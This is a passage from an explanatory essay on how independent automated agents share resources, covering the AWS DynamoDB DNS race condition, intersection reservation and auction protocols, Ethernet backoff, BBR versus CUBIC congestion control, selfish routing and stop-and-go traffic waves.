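The Enactors did have a rule for taking turns. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, described it in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An Enactor had to hold a lock before it could change an address, and if another held the lock, it had to back off and try again later. One Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row, and the repeated delays put it so far behind. The lock ensured that only one Enactor wrote at a time, but not that its plan was up to date. To prevent outdated writes, the system would have to check the plan's age at the moment of writing, so that nothing could change between the check and the write.

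The Planner was still producing good plans, so the next update should soon have repaired the damage. But according to Kazuya's transcript, each update also had to save the current plan as a fallback, and there was no longer a current plan. The software couldn't handle this, so none of the Enactors could install anything. People had to repair the entry by hand, and many of their tools didn't work because they relied on the Enactor. The fault began at 11:48 pm, engineers traced it to DNS by 12:38 am, and they restored the entry at 2:25 am. AWS then switched off this automation worldwide until it had fixed the fault.

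Recovery brought more problems of the other kinds. The system that manages AWS's servers had to renew a short-term claim on each one, but there were so many servers that claims expired before it finished, and it had to start on them again. Engineers ended this livelock by holding back new requests and restarting machines. Later that morning, an automatic health check alternately failed and passed servers whose network settings had not yet arrived, repeatedly taking working equipment out of service and bringing it back until engineers turned off part of the automation at 9:36 am.

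AWS owned every program involved, so it could read all their logs and stop any program. Its system wasn't a shared environment by the definition used here. If the Enactors had belonged to three companies, each company would have seen only its own records, and A's records would have shown a plan that passed its check and took effect.

### Whether abler agents would manage alone

Much of the software in these cases was simple, and some evidence suggests that more capable agents will sort out their conflicts unaided. Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 5% when its instructions asked it to consider what the others would do, without supplying a rule. In the simulated kitchens of Chirra and colleagues, programs written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 worked well with unfamiliar partners. A language model in Mathbot's place could have read the page's history, noticed the same links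 changing back every month or two, and asked FrescoBot's owner about it.

AWS's engineers also used an AI assistant, Amazon Q, to investigate the outage afterwards. It first pointed to an effect of the fault instead of the cause, but later helped them find where the running code departed from its original design, which was sound.

Capable agents still need a shared rule. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow street, each with a sensible rule for who goes first. One gives priority to the car that arrived first, and the other to the car with less room to reverse. If the two rules are unrelated, they pick the same car half the time, which settles the conflict. A quarter of the time both cars decide to go, and in the remaining quarter both decide to wait. Reasoning better within either rule doesn't change these proportions. The cars have to discover that their rules differ and agree on one, either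 by exchanging messages or by watching each other move over several rounds.

More thought can make race conditions more likely, because it lengthens the time between checking the shared state and acting on it. If other agents change that state at random, once every 20 seconds on average, the chance that it has changed *d* seconds after an agent checks it is 1 − *e*^(−*d*/20). That is about 0.05% for a simple program that acts within a hundredth of a second, and 39% for an agent that deliberates for ten seconds. A capable agent can check again before it acts, but the final check and the action have to be a single step, and only the system that the agents are writing to can guarantee that.

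Some conflicts also reflect a real disagreement between owners. Mathbot's lists linked to pages that Wikipedia's guidelines discourage linking to, and other bots kept changing the links to comply. Mathbot's developer found the links useful and wanted an exception. Dozens of people joined the argument, which lasted two months and ran to 17,500 words before they agreed to keep two separate sets of lists. More capable bots would have pursued their owners' opposing aims more skilfully, and perhaps for longer.

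An agent may correctly identify a problem but lack the authority to fix it. On Wikipedia, any administrator can block a malfunctioning bot, whoever owns it. But if a Waymo had determined that the Cybercab needed to reverse another ten metres, it would have had no way to communicate this to the Cybercab, and Tesla's software would have had no reason to comply.

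## Rules for taking turns and sharing capacity

A *protocol* is a fixed set of rules for who may act or send a message, when, and in what form. If the three robotaxis in the Austin standoff had shared a protocol for narrow streets, none would have needed to predict what another company's software would do. Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli (2020), in *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles*, set two conditions for such rules. *Safety* means that nothing bad ever happens, such as two cars colliding at a junction, and *liveness* means that something good eventually happens, such as every car getting across. A rule that keeps every car waiting forever is safe but fails on liveness. Rules that meet both can still differ in quality, for instance in how long the average car waits.

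### A junction without traffic lights

The best-known protocol for automated cars replaces traffic lights with reservations. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, put a computer called the intersection manager at a simulated junction. Cars book their way across:

1. An approaching car sends a request with its arrival time, speed, size, direction, and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
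2. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path, noting which tiles the car would occupy at each moment, plus a margin for error.
3. If another car has already reserved one of those tiles for the same moment, the manager refuses. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and tells the car what speed to keep.
4. A car that gets a refusal slows down and asks again. No car may enter without a reservation, so a lost message causes a delay and not a crash.

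With three lanes in each direction, the average delay reached only 0.35 seconds in the heaviest traffic tested. A version that made every car stop first, as at a stop sign, delayed cars by about 3 seconds even in light traffic. In an earlier simulation with single lanes and about one car arriving per second, queues at traffic lights grew without limit, while reservations added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip. Reservations reduce delay by timing cars so closely that traffic from all four directions crosses at once, with gaps that no human driver would accept.

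A manager doesn't guarantee that every car eventually gets through. In the earlier simulation, cars had to hold a constant speed while crossing. A car that slowed down occupied its tiles for longer, so the manager refused the next car, which slowed down too, and in heavy traffic the junction could come to a standstill. Dresner and Stone fixed this by letting cars accelerate as they crossed. They also found that cars further back in a lane sometimes reserved tiles that the car at the front needed, then couldn't use them because that car was in the way. The manager now rejects requests from cars further back until the front car has its reservation.

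These delays assume that every car is automated. For mixed traffic, Dresner and Stone kept the lights for human drivers and let automated cars cross on red if they could get a reservation. With many human drivers, the lights have to turn green for all lanes from one direction at a time. That leaves little of the junction free for reservations, so the system does little better than ordinary lights. When people drive fewer than about 10% of the cars, the lights can turn green for one lane at a time, and delays fall sharply. Most of the benefit therefore comes at the end of the transition to automated cars. When human drivers made up 5% of traffic, they waited much longer than the automated cars, and on quiet roads they waited longer than at an ordinary traffic light.

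Pedestrians and cyclists press a button to alert the manager, which gives them time to cross. Dresner and Stone describe this only briefly and simulated only vehicles, but a rough calculation shows how much crossings would delay cars. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second needs about 17 seconds to cross six lanes. If two cars arrive every second, about 35 arrive in that time. Each car uses two of the junction's four arms, so about half of them have to wait for the pedestrian, many for much longer than 0.35 seconds. With people crossing every minute or two, much of the advantage over traffic lights would disappear.

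The close timing also makes every car depend on the manager. Near misses are routine, so cars in the junction have to ignore sensor readings that would make them brake on an open road. Dresner and Stone tested what happens when one car stops dead in a junction with six lanes in each direction. If the manager kept granting reservations, an average of 91 cars crashed. The average fell to 3.2 if the manager stopped granting them at once, and to 1.8 if it also sent a warning that every car received. A five-second delay in noticing the crash cancelled out the benefit of the warning.

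### Settling the order without a manager

A manager at every quiet crossroads would cost too much. VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Replacing the Stop Sign*, had cars work out the order among themselves. Each car repeatedly broadcasts a claim with its identity, its path, when it will enter and leave the junction, and whether it has already stopped there. If two claims conflict, all the cars apply the same rules:

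- A stopped car goes before a moving one.
- Of two moving cars, the one that would clear the junction first has priority.
- Of two stopped cars, the one on the right has priority.
- If neither is on the other's right, a car going straight goes before one that is turning.
- If the cars are still tied, the one with the lower vehicle identification number goes first.

The last rule ranks cars by number. This is arbitrary, but it always breaks a tie because no two cars have the same number. It would work between rival companies' cars as long as both companies used the same list of rules.

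At a crossroads with one lane each way and fewer than 0.2 cars a second, this system caused almost no delay, compared with about 3 seconds for a stop sign and 18 for a traffic light. Queues began to form at about 0.4 cars a second. Lost messages are more dangerous here than with a manager, because a car that receives no messages acts as if the way is clear. The system behaved normally when fewer than 40% of messages were lost. At losses of 40–60%, cars collided in 5 of 1,200 half-hour simulations, and at 70%, in 7 of 200.

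A car can gain by falsely claiming to have stopped, since that gives it priority over all the moving cars. The protocol has no penalty for this. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest random checks, like those that catch drivers who ignore stop signs. Each message carries a digital signature, so a car can't lie under another car's name.

Tests since then have mostly been small. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that researchers have evaluated roadside junction management mainly in simulation. In its own test, a roadside system ranked five model cars. The system let the first two cross together at 0.5 metres per second because their paths didn't conflict, and slowed the third to 0.4. In a second test, it let a human-driven car cross before returning to its ranking. In *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with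 Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026), model cars crossed a junction without signals and without stopping. These tests show that the messages and software work together on real hardware, but they don't show that cars could safely pass within a fraction of a second of each other at 50 kilometres per hour on a wet road.

### Paying to go first

If the junction manager serves cars in the order they ask, an empty robotaxi gets the same priority as one taking somebody to hospital. *LIDSA* (2026) tries to correct this by assigning right of way according to each car's intent and priority, with fixed safety checks on the result. But this requires reliable information about how urgent each trip is, and passengers can exaggerate the urgency without penalty.

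When agents bid for priority, exaggerating how much they need it can cost them money. In *Auction-Based Autonomous Intersection Management* (2013), Dustin Carlino, Stephen Boyles and Peter Stone had each car's software bid on its passenger's behalf. Suppose the higher bidder goes first and pays the loser's bid. If going first is worth 50 cents to one passenger and 10 cents to another, and each car bids that value, the car that bids 50 cents wins and pays 10 cents. Neither passenger gains by misstating the value, because a car's own bid affects whether it wins but not how much it pays if it does.

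The main objection to auctions is that bids reflect wealth as well as urgency. A cleaner about to be late for work might bid 10 cents, while a rich passenger on the way to lunch bids 50 without noticing the cost. If every junction holds an auction, the same people will wait at all of them, on roads that everyone's taxes paid for. Carlino and colleagues address this with a system agent that places extra bids to keep travel times reasonable for drivers with small budgets.

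Another answer is to replace money with credits. In *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (2019), Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed that agents earn "karma" when they give way and spend it when they want to go first. This removes the advantage of wealth if nobody can buy karma. It also requires a trustworthy record of every car's balance. The owner of a large fleet might still have an advantage if its idle cars could earn karma for its busy ones to spend.

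### Waiting for a random time

Computers on early networks had to share a channel without a central controller or a priority order. On the original Ethernet, which Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs described in 1976, many computers used one cable. If two transmitted at once, they garbled each other's data. Both could detect this and stop, but if they waited the same length of time before retrying, their transmissions would collide again.

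When two senders collide, each waits a random time before retrying. After the first collision, each picks one of two time slots at random, so they collide again with probability 1/2. After a second collision they pick from four slots, and after a third from eight. The chance of colliding on all three retries is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/64.

Doubling the number of slots adapts the waiting time to the number of senders without anyone counting them. Two senders rarely need more than a few slots, so they lose little time. If 100 senders choose between two slots, both slots will almost certainly have more than one sender. With 128 slots, the chance that exactly one sender picks any given slot is about 36%, so data gets through.

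The rule treats all senders alike on the first try but not always afterwards. Suppose one of two senders gets through after a collision, immediately has more to send, and collides with the other again. The winner again picks from two slots, while the loser now picks from four. The winner goes first with probability 5/8 and the loser with probability 1/8, and otherwise they collide, so one lucky win early on can lead to several in a row.

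Random delay also depends on senders being willing to wait. A sender that always takes the first slot never loses to one that picks its delay at random, though the two may collide. Wired networks have mostly avoided this problem by giving each computer its own line to a switch, but Wi-Fi devices share a radio channel and still wait a random time before sending.

Waiting a random time before retrying suits conflicts in which a failed attempt does little harm. A collision between messages on a cable wastes a tiny fraction of a second. Two cars stopped on a narrow street could also use the method, if each waited a random time and then moved only if the other was still stationary. It would be a poor way for two cars approaching at speed to decide who brakes. It can also waste time, as it did for the dining philosophers who delayed at random instead of following a fixed order.

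### Add a little, then halve

Many senders transmit at once over a long-distance internet link, and each has to set its own speed. When data arrives faster than the link can carry it, it queues at a router, which discards whatever arrives once the queue is full. In October 1986, data between two sites in Berkeley, only 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Van Jacobson's *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) described this collapse and helped establish the remedy, in which each sender speeds up by a small fixed amount for every round trip without a loss and halves its rate when it detects one.

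The senders don't know who else is on the link, but this rule evens out their shares. Suppose the link can carry 100 units, and sender A starts with 85 and sender B with 15.

| Stage | Sender A | Sender B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link full | 85 | 15 | 70 |
| Both halve | 42.5 | 7.5 | 35 |
| Both add 25, link full | 67.5 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Both halve | 33.75 | 16.25 | 17.5 |
| Both add 25, link full | 58.75 | 41.25 | 17.5 |

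Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap unchanged, and halving both rates halves the gap. After ten halvings, the gap falls from 70 to less than 0.1. If the senders cut their rates by a fixed amount instead of halving them, the gap would stay at 70. If they raised and cut their rates by percentages, A would always have 85% of the traffic. Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain analysed these combinations in 1989.

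Real senders don't fit the example exactly. A sender with a shorter round trip increases its rate more often and ends up with a larger share. The rule also evens out shares between connections rather than between people, so a program with nine connections gets 90% of a link it shares with a program that has one.

### When some senders follow a greedier rule

Nothing forces a sender to halve its rate after a loss. *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid, 2025) describes CUBIC and BBR as the two dominant congestion-control rules on the internet. CUBIC slows down after a loss, as older rules do, but cuts the amount of data it has in transit by 30% instead of half. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, sets its speed from estimates of the link's capacity and the shortest round-trip time. Its first version, BBRv1, largely ignores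 losses.

Scherrer and colleagues ran ten connections over one link, in every mix of BBRv1 and CUBIC. The BBR connections consistently took more than their share, especially when they were in a minority. Part of the reason is a measurement error. About every ten seconds, BBR nearly stops sending for a fifth of a second so that the queue can drain and it can measure the round-trip time without queueing delay. CUBIC keeps sending, so the queue may not drain. BBR then includes the queueing delay in its estimate (which was 34% too high in one run) and puts more data in transit. This causes losses, which make CUBIC slow down. At the next measurement there is less CUBIC traffic in the queue, so BBR's estimate is accurate and it slows down, which lets CUBIC recover. This cycle can repeat indefinitely.

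Google has since revised BBR twice. Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, report that all Google sites were using the third version, BBRv3, by 2025. They score harm on a scale where zero means that CUBIC loses no more than it would under equal sharing. With five CUBIC connections and one BBR connection on a fairly slow link, the score was 0.68 for BBRv1 and 0.09 for BBRv3. On fast links with long delays, however, the two versions did about the same harm. BBRv3 also did little to speed up a long CUBIC download's recovery after a burst of short BBR connections. In one long-delay test, though, a single CUBIC connection dominated three using BBRv1.

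Other measurements of how fairly BBRv3 shares capacity differ. Some routers mark packets to warn of congestion before discarding any. Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues, in *BBRv3 in the public Internet*, found that with such marks a single BBRv3 connection can take more than about 99% of the capacity. *Should BBR be the default TCP Congestion Control Protocol?* (2025) argues that BBRv3 often shares evenly with CUBIC when routers use marks or have short queues, and much less evenly when queues are long. De Silva, Pokhrel and Kua (2026), in *Unveiling TCP BBR Dominance in Starlink Internet*, tested BBRv3 over the satellite network Starlink from six cities and concluded that its advantage was a better balance of fairness, loss and delay, not aggressive capture of bandwidth. BBRv3 seems to share capacity much more fairly than BBRv1 in many conditions but still very unfairly in some, so an average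 over all conditions would mean little.

BBRv3 can also preserve inequality among its own connections. *BBRv3 Startup Behavior* finds that connections that start with a larger share of the capacity may keep it until they end, whereas under the older rule each halving would have narrowed the gap.

Senders that hold back more than their neighbours get less of a shared link. *TCP ROCCET* (2025) tests a cautious variant of CUBIC designed for mobile networks. Against a single BBRv3 connection, the variant always got less than 30% of the link, and its share fell as the router's queue got longer. In long queues, it got an even smaller share against ordinary CUBIC. An operator that cares about its own speed therefore has a reason to choose a greedier rule, although the advantage shrinks as others do the same.

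The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, can only persuade others to follow them. Its guidance is to consider whether a new rule could do more harm than those it has already standardised, and Ware and colleagues report that BBRv3 must coexist better with CUBIC before it can become a standard. The IETF's *Insights into BBRv3's Performance and Behavior* (2025), a presentation to the responsible working group, confirmed that BBRv3 was unfair to CUBIC and slow to reach equal shares. In March 2026 the specification was still a draft, and *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026) listed its intended status as "experimental". By then Google had been using BBRv3 on its own sites for some time.

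Routers can also enforce sharing directly. Under *fair queuing*, a router keeps a separate queue for each connection and serves them in turn, so a sender that goes too fast mostly lengthens its own queue. *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks* (2025) found that BBRv1 often starved its competitors when the router used one common queue, and that the router's queuing rule affected how BBRv3 and CUBIC shared a link.

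### Two roads and selfish drivers

Drivers choosing a route also share capacity. A classic example, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, shows how selfish choices can make the average trip longer. Two roads lead to the same place. One always takes 1 hour, and the other takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of all cars on it.

A selfish driver always takes the second road, since it never takes more than an hour. Every driver does this, so *x* = 1 and every trip takes an hour. If a planner could assign the cars, the average time would be *x* × *x* + (1 − *x*) × 1. This is lowest at *x* = 1/2, where half the cars take 30 minutes and half take an hour, for an average of 45 minutes. Selfish choice therefore makes the average trip a third longer than it has to be. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) that the increase is never more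 than a third in any network where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic.

Now suppose that some cars are altruistic, meaning that they choose the route that minimises everyone's total travel time. They take the fixed road:

| Altruistic cars | Their trip | Selfish cars' trip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 60 min | 1 hour |
| 10% | 60 min | 54 min | 0.91 hours |
| 25% | 60 min | 45 min | 0.8125 hours |
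| 50% | 60 min | 30 min | 0.75 hours |

Nobody is worse off than before, but the selfish drivers get the whole benefit. A robotaxi company that routed its cars this way would be selling 60-minute rides while its competitors offered 45-minute ones. A toll on the second road could produce the best split without altruism if it equaled the value drivers place on half an hour of their time.

### When altruistic cars help, harm or change nothing

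The two-road result doesn't hold for every network. In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, Yi and Wei (2026) worked out conditions for three outcomes. In their model, human drivers minimise their own travel time and automated cars minimise total travel time. The travel time on each road is its empty-road time plus an amount that grows with traffic.

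Altruistic cars never make traffic worse if the routes are parallel roads, or a chain of such sections in which every car passes through the same points. The same is true of any network where no route ends up with more human drivers than before, because the automated cars have then only replaced human drivers, without pushing others onto worse routes.

Altruistic cars change nothing if every route takes the same time when empty. Suppose one road takes 2*x* hours when a fraction *x* of the cars use it, and the other takes *y* hours when a fraction *y* use it. Selfish drivers put one-third of the cars on the first road and two-thirds on the second, so both roads take 40 minutes. This is already the best split, so altruistic cars can't improve it.

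A small number of altruistic cars can increase total travel time by moving to a route that selfish drivers avoid. Yi and Wei add the extra time the detour takes to the change in everyone else's travel time once human drivers have adjusted. If the sum is positive, total travel time rises. Their proof assumes that travel times rise linearly with traffic and that a few technical conditions hold. In their six-road example, total travel time rises as the share of altruistic cars grows from zero to about 5%.

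Their travel-time formulas show how this happens. With no altruistic cars, every trip takes about 13.9 units of time, and an unused bypass would take 18.3. Altruistic cars take the bypass because they would delay others even more on the usual routes. That makes the usual routes faster, and some selfish drivers switch to a zigzag route on which each car delays others the most. When 4% of cars are altruistic, selfish drivers save about 0.2 units each, but this doesn't quite make up for the altruistic cars' longer trips, so total travel time rises by only about 0.1%. With different numbers for the bypass, altruistic cars reduced total travel time.

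Yi and Wei prove that a central controller for the whole automated fleet reaches the same equilibrium as individually altruistic cars, provided that travel times rise linearly or ever more steeply with traffic and that the fleet and human drivers choose at the same time. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) instead models a fleet that chooses first, on a stretch of highway where traffic joining and leaving has to cross. Adding automated cars never increased the total delay, but reduced it only when their share passed certain thresholds. A city that measured the effect of a small fleet might therefore find nothing and wrongly conclude that a larger one wouldn't help either.

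### What each rule needs

The rules differ in what has to be in place before they work, and in what an agent can gain by breaking them.

| Rule | Trusted manager | Identity | Chance | Voluntary restraint | What a cheat can gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction reservations | Yes | Yes | No | Little | Little, since entering without a slot risks a crash |
| Claims between cars | No | Yes | No | Some | An earlier turn, by claiming to have stopped |
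| Bidding | Yes | Yes, with payment | No | Little | Little, if payment is secure |
| Random delay | No | No | Yes | Yes | An earlier turn, by not waiting |
| Add and halve | No | No | No | Yes | A larger share |
| Fair queuing | Yes, the router | Yes, of connections | No | No | Extra shares, by opening more connections |
| Altruistic routing | No | No | No | Yes | A shorter trip |

Rules that rely on restraint are the easiest to introduce and to exploit. The "add and halve" rule has still survived on the internet for decades, probably because most people never change the rule that comes with their operating system. The few software makers who chose the rule for nearly everyone had little to gain from being greedy. Google, by contrast, wrote its own rule and also ran some of the busiest sites, so it could change how a large part of the world's traffic behaved without asking anyone.

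Robotaxi companies are in a similar position, because each chooses the rule for its whole fleet and profits if its own cars arrive sooner. Restraint is therefore a weak basis for sharing streets between rival fleets, unless a city can detect greedy rules and charge companies for using them. Reservations depend less on goodwill, but somebody has to pay for a manager at each junction, and every company has to accept the manager's decisions.

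## How small disturbances grow into jams and crashes

In most driving, cars follow one another along a lane, each adjusting its speed to the car in front. A jam can build up even when every car drives safely. Something similar can happen in markets, where trading programs respond to price changes that other programs have just caused.

A line of vehicles has *string stability* if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from one vehicle to the next. To test for this, engineers suppose that the lead car's speed rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The car behind follows the same rhythm, but its speed may swing by more or by less. The *gain* is the size of the follower's swing divided by the size of the leader's, and it usually differs between fast and slow rhythms. A line of identical cars is string stable if the gain does not exceed 1 at any rhythm.

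Gains multiply from car to car. If each car amplifies a slowdown by 5%, it is 2.65 times as large after 20 cars (1.05²⁰), whereas if each car damps it by 5%, it shrinks to 0.36 times its original size (0.95²⁰). Suppose traffic is moving at 10 metres per second and the lead car briefly slows by 2 metres per second. With 5% damping, the twentieth follower slows by only 0.7 metres per second and may not notice. With 5% amplification, it slows by 5.3 metres per second, and the thirty-third follower stops.

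In the second line, each car slows only slightly more than the one ahead, so no single car does anything alarming. A test of one car following one leader could easily miss how the slowing grows along the line, because the follower returns to a steady speed after every disturbance.

Disturbances often grow because cars react late to the car ahead. By the time a follower reacts, it has already lost part of its gap, so it has to slow down more than the leader did to get the gap back. Longer gaps allow a gentler response but leave room for fewer cars.

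Because gains multiply, one car that damps strongly can make up for many that amplify. To cancel out 20 cars that each add 5%, it would have to pass on only 38% of the disturbance it receives. It can do this by leaving a large gap ahead and letting that gap shrink and grow while holding its own speed nearly constant.

### Jams without an obstacle

Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues showed in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks* (2008) that drivers can cause a jam on a road with no junctions, lane changes or narrow stretches. They put 22 cars on a 230-metre circular track and asked the drivers to cruise at about 30 kilometres per hour. Traffic flowed freely at first, but small differences in speed grew until several cars at a time were stopping, and the cluster of stopped cars moved backwards round the track. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2024) credits this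 experiment as the first to show that unstable driving alone can cause such waves.

Stop-and-go waves on real motorways travel against the traffic at 10–20 kilometres per hour, according to *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025). Some keep their shape for tens of kilometres. Cars can leave a wave at a rate up to 25% below the road's normal capacity, so a wave can reduce the number of cars the road carries as well as waste fuel.

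Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment on a slightly larger circle, with 21 or 22 cars. One of them could control its own speed, although a person always steered it. All the cars started under human control, and waves appeared every time. After at least 45 seconds of this, the researchers switched one car to a wave-damping method. They tried three:

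- Software held the car at a speed close to the average for the whole circle, which an observer supplied, and slowed down only when the gap became unsafe.
- A trained human driver did the same thing.
- Software estimated the average speed from the car's own recent speeds, without outside help.

All three methods damped the waves. They cut fuel consumption by up to 40% and raised the number of cars passing a given point by up to 15%. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that in one run, the wave returned after the researchers handed control of the car back to its driver at the end.

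The trained driver's success means that the benefit came from a way of driving, not from automation itself. People could in principle drive like this already. Police cars in California sometimes do something similar, swerving across lanes to slow the traffic behind them, as He and colleagues mention.

The track favoured the method in several ways. The drivers were told to emphasise catching up whenever a gap opened, so that they wouldn't smooth the traffic themselves, and this probably made the waves worse. Nobody could overtake or cut in. Because the track was a circle, the controlled car's influence also came round to the cars ahead of it, which doesn't happen on an open road. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, add that the circle had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as real motorways, and that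 all the cars drove at less than 30 miles per hour. They list a saving of 15% for the first method, based on a standard emissions model, compared with the best measured figure of 40%.

### Cruise control that makes waves worse

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front, is already common. In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?* (2020), George Gunter and colleagues tested the systems in seven 2018 car models and found that all seven amplified disturbances, even though such systems don't get tired or distracted.

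They inferred this from a mathematical model fitted to each car's behaviour, then checked it for one car model by driving eight identical cars in a line. A slowdown of 6 miles per hour at the front grew to 25 miles per hour at the back, where the last car's system switched itself off. On average, each of the seven following cars increased the slowdown by about 23%, far more than the 5% in the example.

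A buyer test-driving such a car can judge its comfort and the gap it keeps, but won't see what happens ten cars behind. Manufacturers therefore have little commercial reason to improve string stability, much as a robotaxi company has little reason to send its cars by a slower route for other people's benefit.

*Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* (2025) still describes amplification as something observed in commercial systems, though newer cars may behave better than those from 2018. In its simulation of 20 cars following a leader through stop-and-go traffic, replacing three human-driven cars with optimally controlled ones cut a measure of total acceleration by 82% and fuel use by 24%. These reductions are close to a best case because the optimisation used the same formula that governed the simulated humans.

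Radio messages also help, because a car can respond to braking several cars ahead before the car directly in front has slowed. Vicente Milanés and colleagues tested this on four production cars and found that the line was more stable with the messages than with the factory-fitted system (*Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in Real Traffic Situations*, 2014). But few cars can send such messages, and a single car without a radio interrupts the chain of messages.

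### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest test on an open road took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, from 14 to 18 November 2022. The CIRCLES project, a group of universities and carmakers, put 100 specially equipped cars into the morning rush hour. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes a system with two layers. A central planner collected traffic data and sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile phone network. Software in each car overrode the factory cruise control and used the car's sensors to determine how closely it could match the target speed, while a person steered.

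The organisers expected the equipped cars to make up 1–3% of the traffic around them. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* suggested that each equipped car could influence up to 20 other cars nearby.

Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, measured what one of the 100 cars did. Its software calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. The first would keep the car safe even if the car ahead braked as hard as possible, the second would bring it to its target speed, and the third would respond to the car ahead as gently as safety allowed. When the software had no information about traffic further ahead, it based the target speed on the average speed of the car ahead over about the length of one wave, so brief stops and starts largely cancelled out.

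A system of 276 roadside cameras tracked every vehicle. Hayat and colleagues compared the speed variance (the average squared deviation from the mean speed) of cars behind the controlled car with that of cars up to 1,400 metres ahead of it.

| Cars included behind the controlled car | Difference in speed variance |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 400 m | −52% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 800 m | −41% |
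| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,200 m | −11% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

Cars within 400 metres behind a controlled car typically deviated from the average speed by about 3.1 metres per second, compared with 4.4 for cars in front. Waves began to reappear about 600 metres behind. At 40 cars per kilometre in each lane, 600 metres of lane holds 24 cars, so keeping a whole lane smooth would take roughly one controlled car in 24 if they were evenly spaced, a little more than the trial's share.

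These figures come from a single wave on one morning. The researchers couldn't rerun that morning without the controlled car, and the traffic ahead may have differed from the traffic behind for other reasons. In another lane, which had no controlled car, the wave continued through the whole stretch. The car therefore probably caused the difference, but one wave is too few to say how large the effect usually is.

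Results for larger groups are scarcer. Ji and colleagues cite a field test by Jang and colleagues in which several controlled vehicles cut carbon dioxide emissions by 12–16%. Ji and colleagues also estimated the potential gain by calculating the smoothest trip each vehicle could have made in nine weeks of rush-hour data from Interstate 24. Each recalculated trip took as long as the original and never fell more than a tenth of a mile (160 metres) behind it. Cars would have emitted 10–14% less carbon dioxide, depending on the lane, and trucks would have saved about twice as much. These estimates assume perfect smoothing and don't include any time saved.

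The limit on the gap matters because some wave-damping methods need gaps of up to 320 metres. In earlier field tests, other drivers moved into such gaps or followed the controlled car too closely. Smoothing can also cause new waves. According to He and colleagues, a Dutch trial in 2010 dissolved some jams by lowering speed limits ahead of them on a 14-kilometre stretch of motorway, but in at least one case the lower limit set off further waves.

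### Why a half-automated road can carry fewer cars

The cars in these trials were meant to smooth traffic, but automated cars now on the road mostly just follow the car ahead. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) estimated how traffic changes as the share of automated cars rises. They fitted the same car-following formula to more than ten million four-second recordings of one vehicle following another, covering all four combinations of human-driven and automated leaders and followers. They then used the results to simulate traffic.

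The number of cars that pass a point in an hour depends on the average *headway*, the time between one car and the next. Headway varies with whether the car in front and the car behind are automated or driven by humans. At 10 metres per second, automated cars kept longer headways than human drivers, especially when they were following a human. Pairs with an automated car behind a human driver are most common when about half the cars are automated.

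An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose humans follow any car at 2 seconds, machines follow machines at 2.2 seconds, and machines follow humans at 3 seconds. If the cars are in random order and the machine share is *m*, the average headway is

2(1 − *m*) + 3*m*(1 − *m*) + 2.2*m*².

With no automated cars, the average headway is 2 seconds and the lane carries 1,800 cars an hour (3,600 ÷ 2). When half the cars are automated, the average headway is 2.3 seconds and the lane carries about 1,565. When all of them are automated, it carries about 1,636. Capacity is therefore lowest partway through the transition. Grouping the automated cars together helps, because fewer of them then follow a human driver.

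This dip is in the flow at one low speed, not in the road's capacity, which is the highest flow it can reach at any speed. At 20 and 30 metres per second, automated cars instead kept shorter headways than people, and a larger share of them raised the flow. A larger share also raised the peak flow in further simulations on a circular road. But once traffic became too dense and slowed down, fully automated traffic had a lower flow than any other mix tested. Automation would therefore help drivers least in slow, crowded traffic.

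Lyu and colleagues also estimated how disturbances grow in lines of 100 vehicles. At 10 metres per second, 5% of simulated lines with the worst mixes amplified a disturbance more than about 3.5 times, which is a gain of only 1.3% for each of the 99 following cars. The amplification was about 1.4 times at 20 metres per second and negligible at 30. It was strongest where automated cars were numerous and close together. Grouping automated cars can therefore increase a road's flow but also make its jams worse.

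The disturbances that grew were slow. Their peaks were about a minute or more apart at 10 metres per second, and much longer apart at higher speeds. A brief test with a few cars could miss them.

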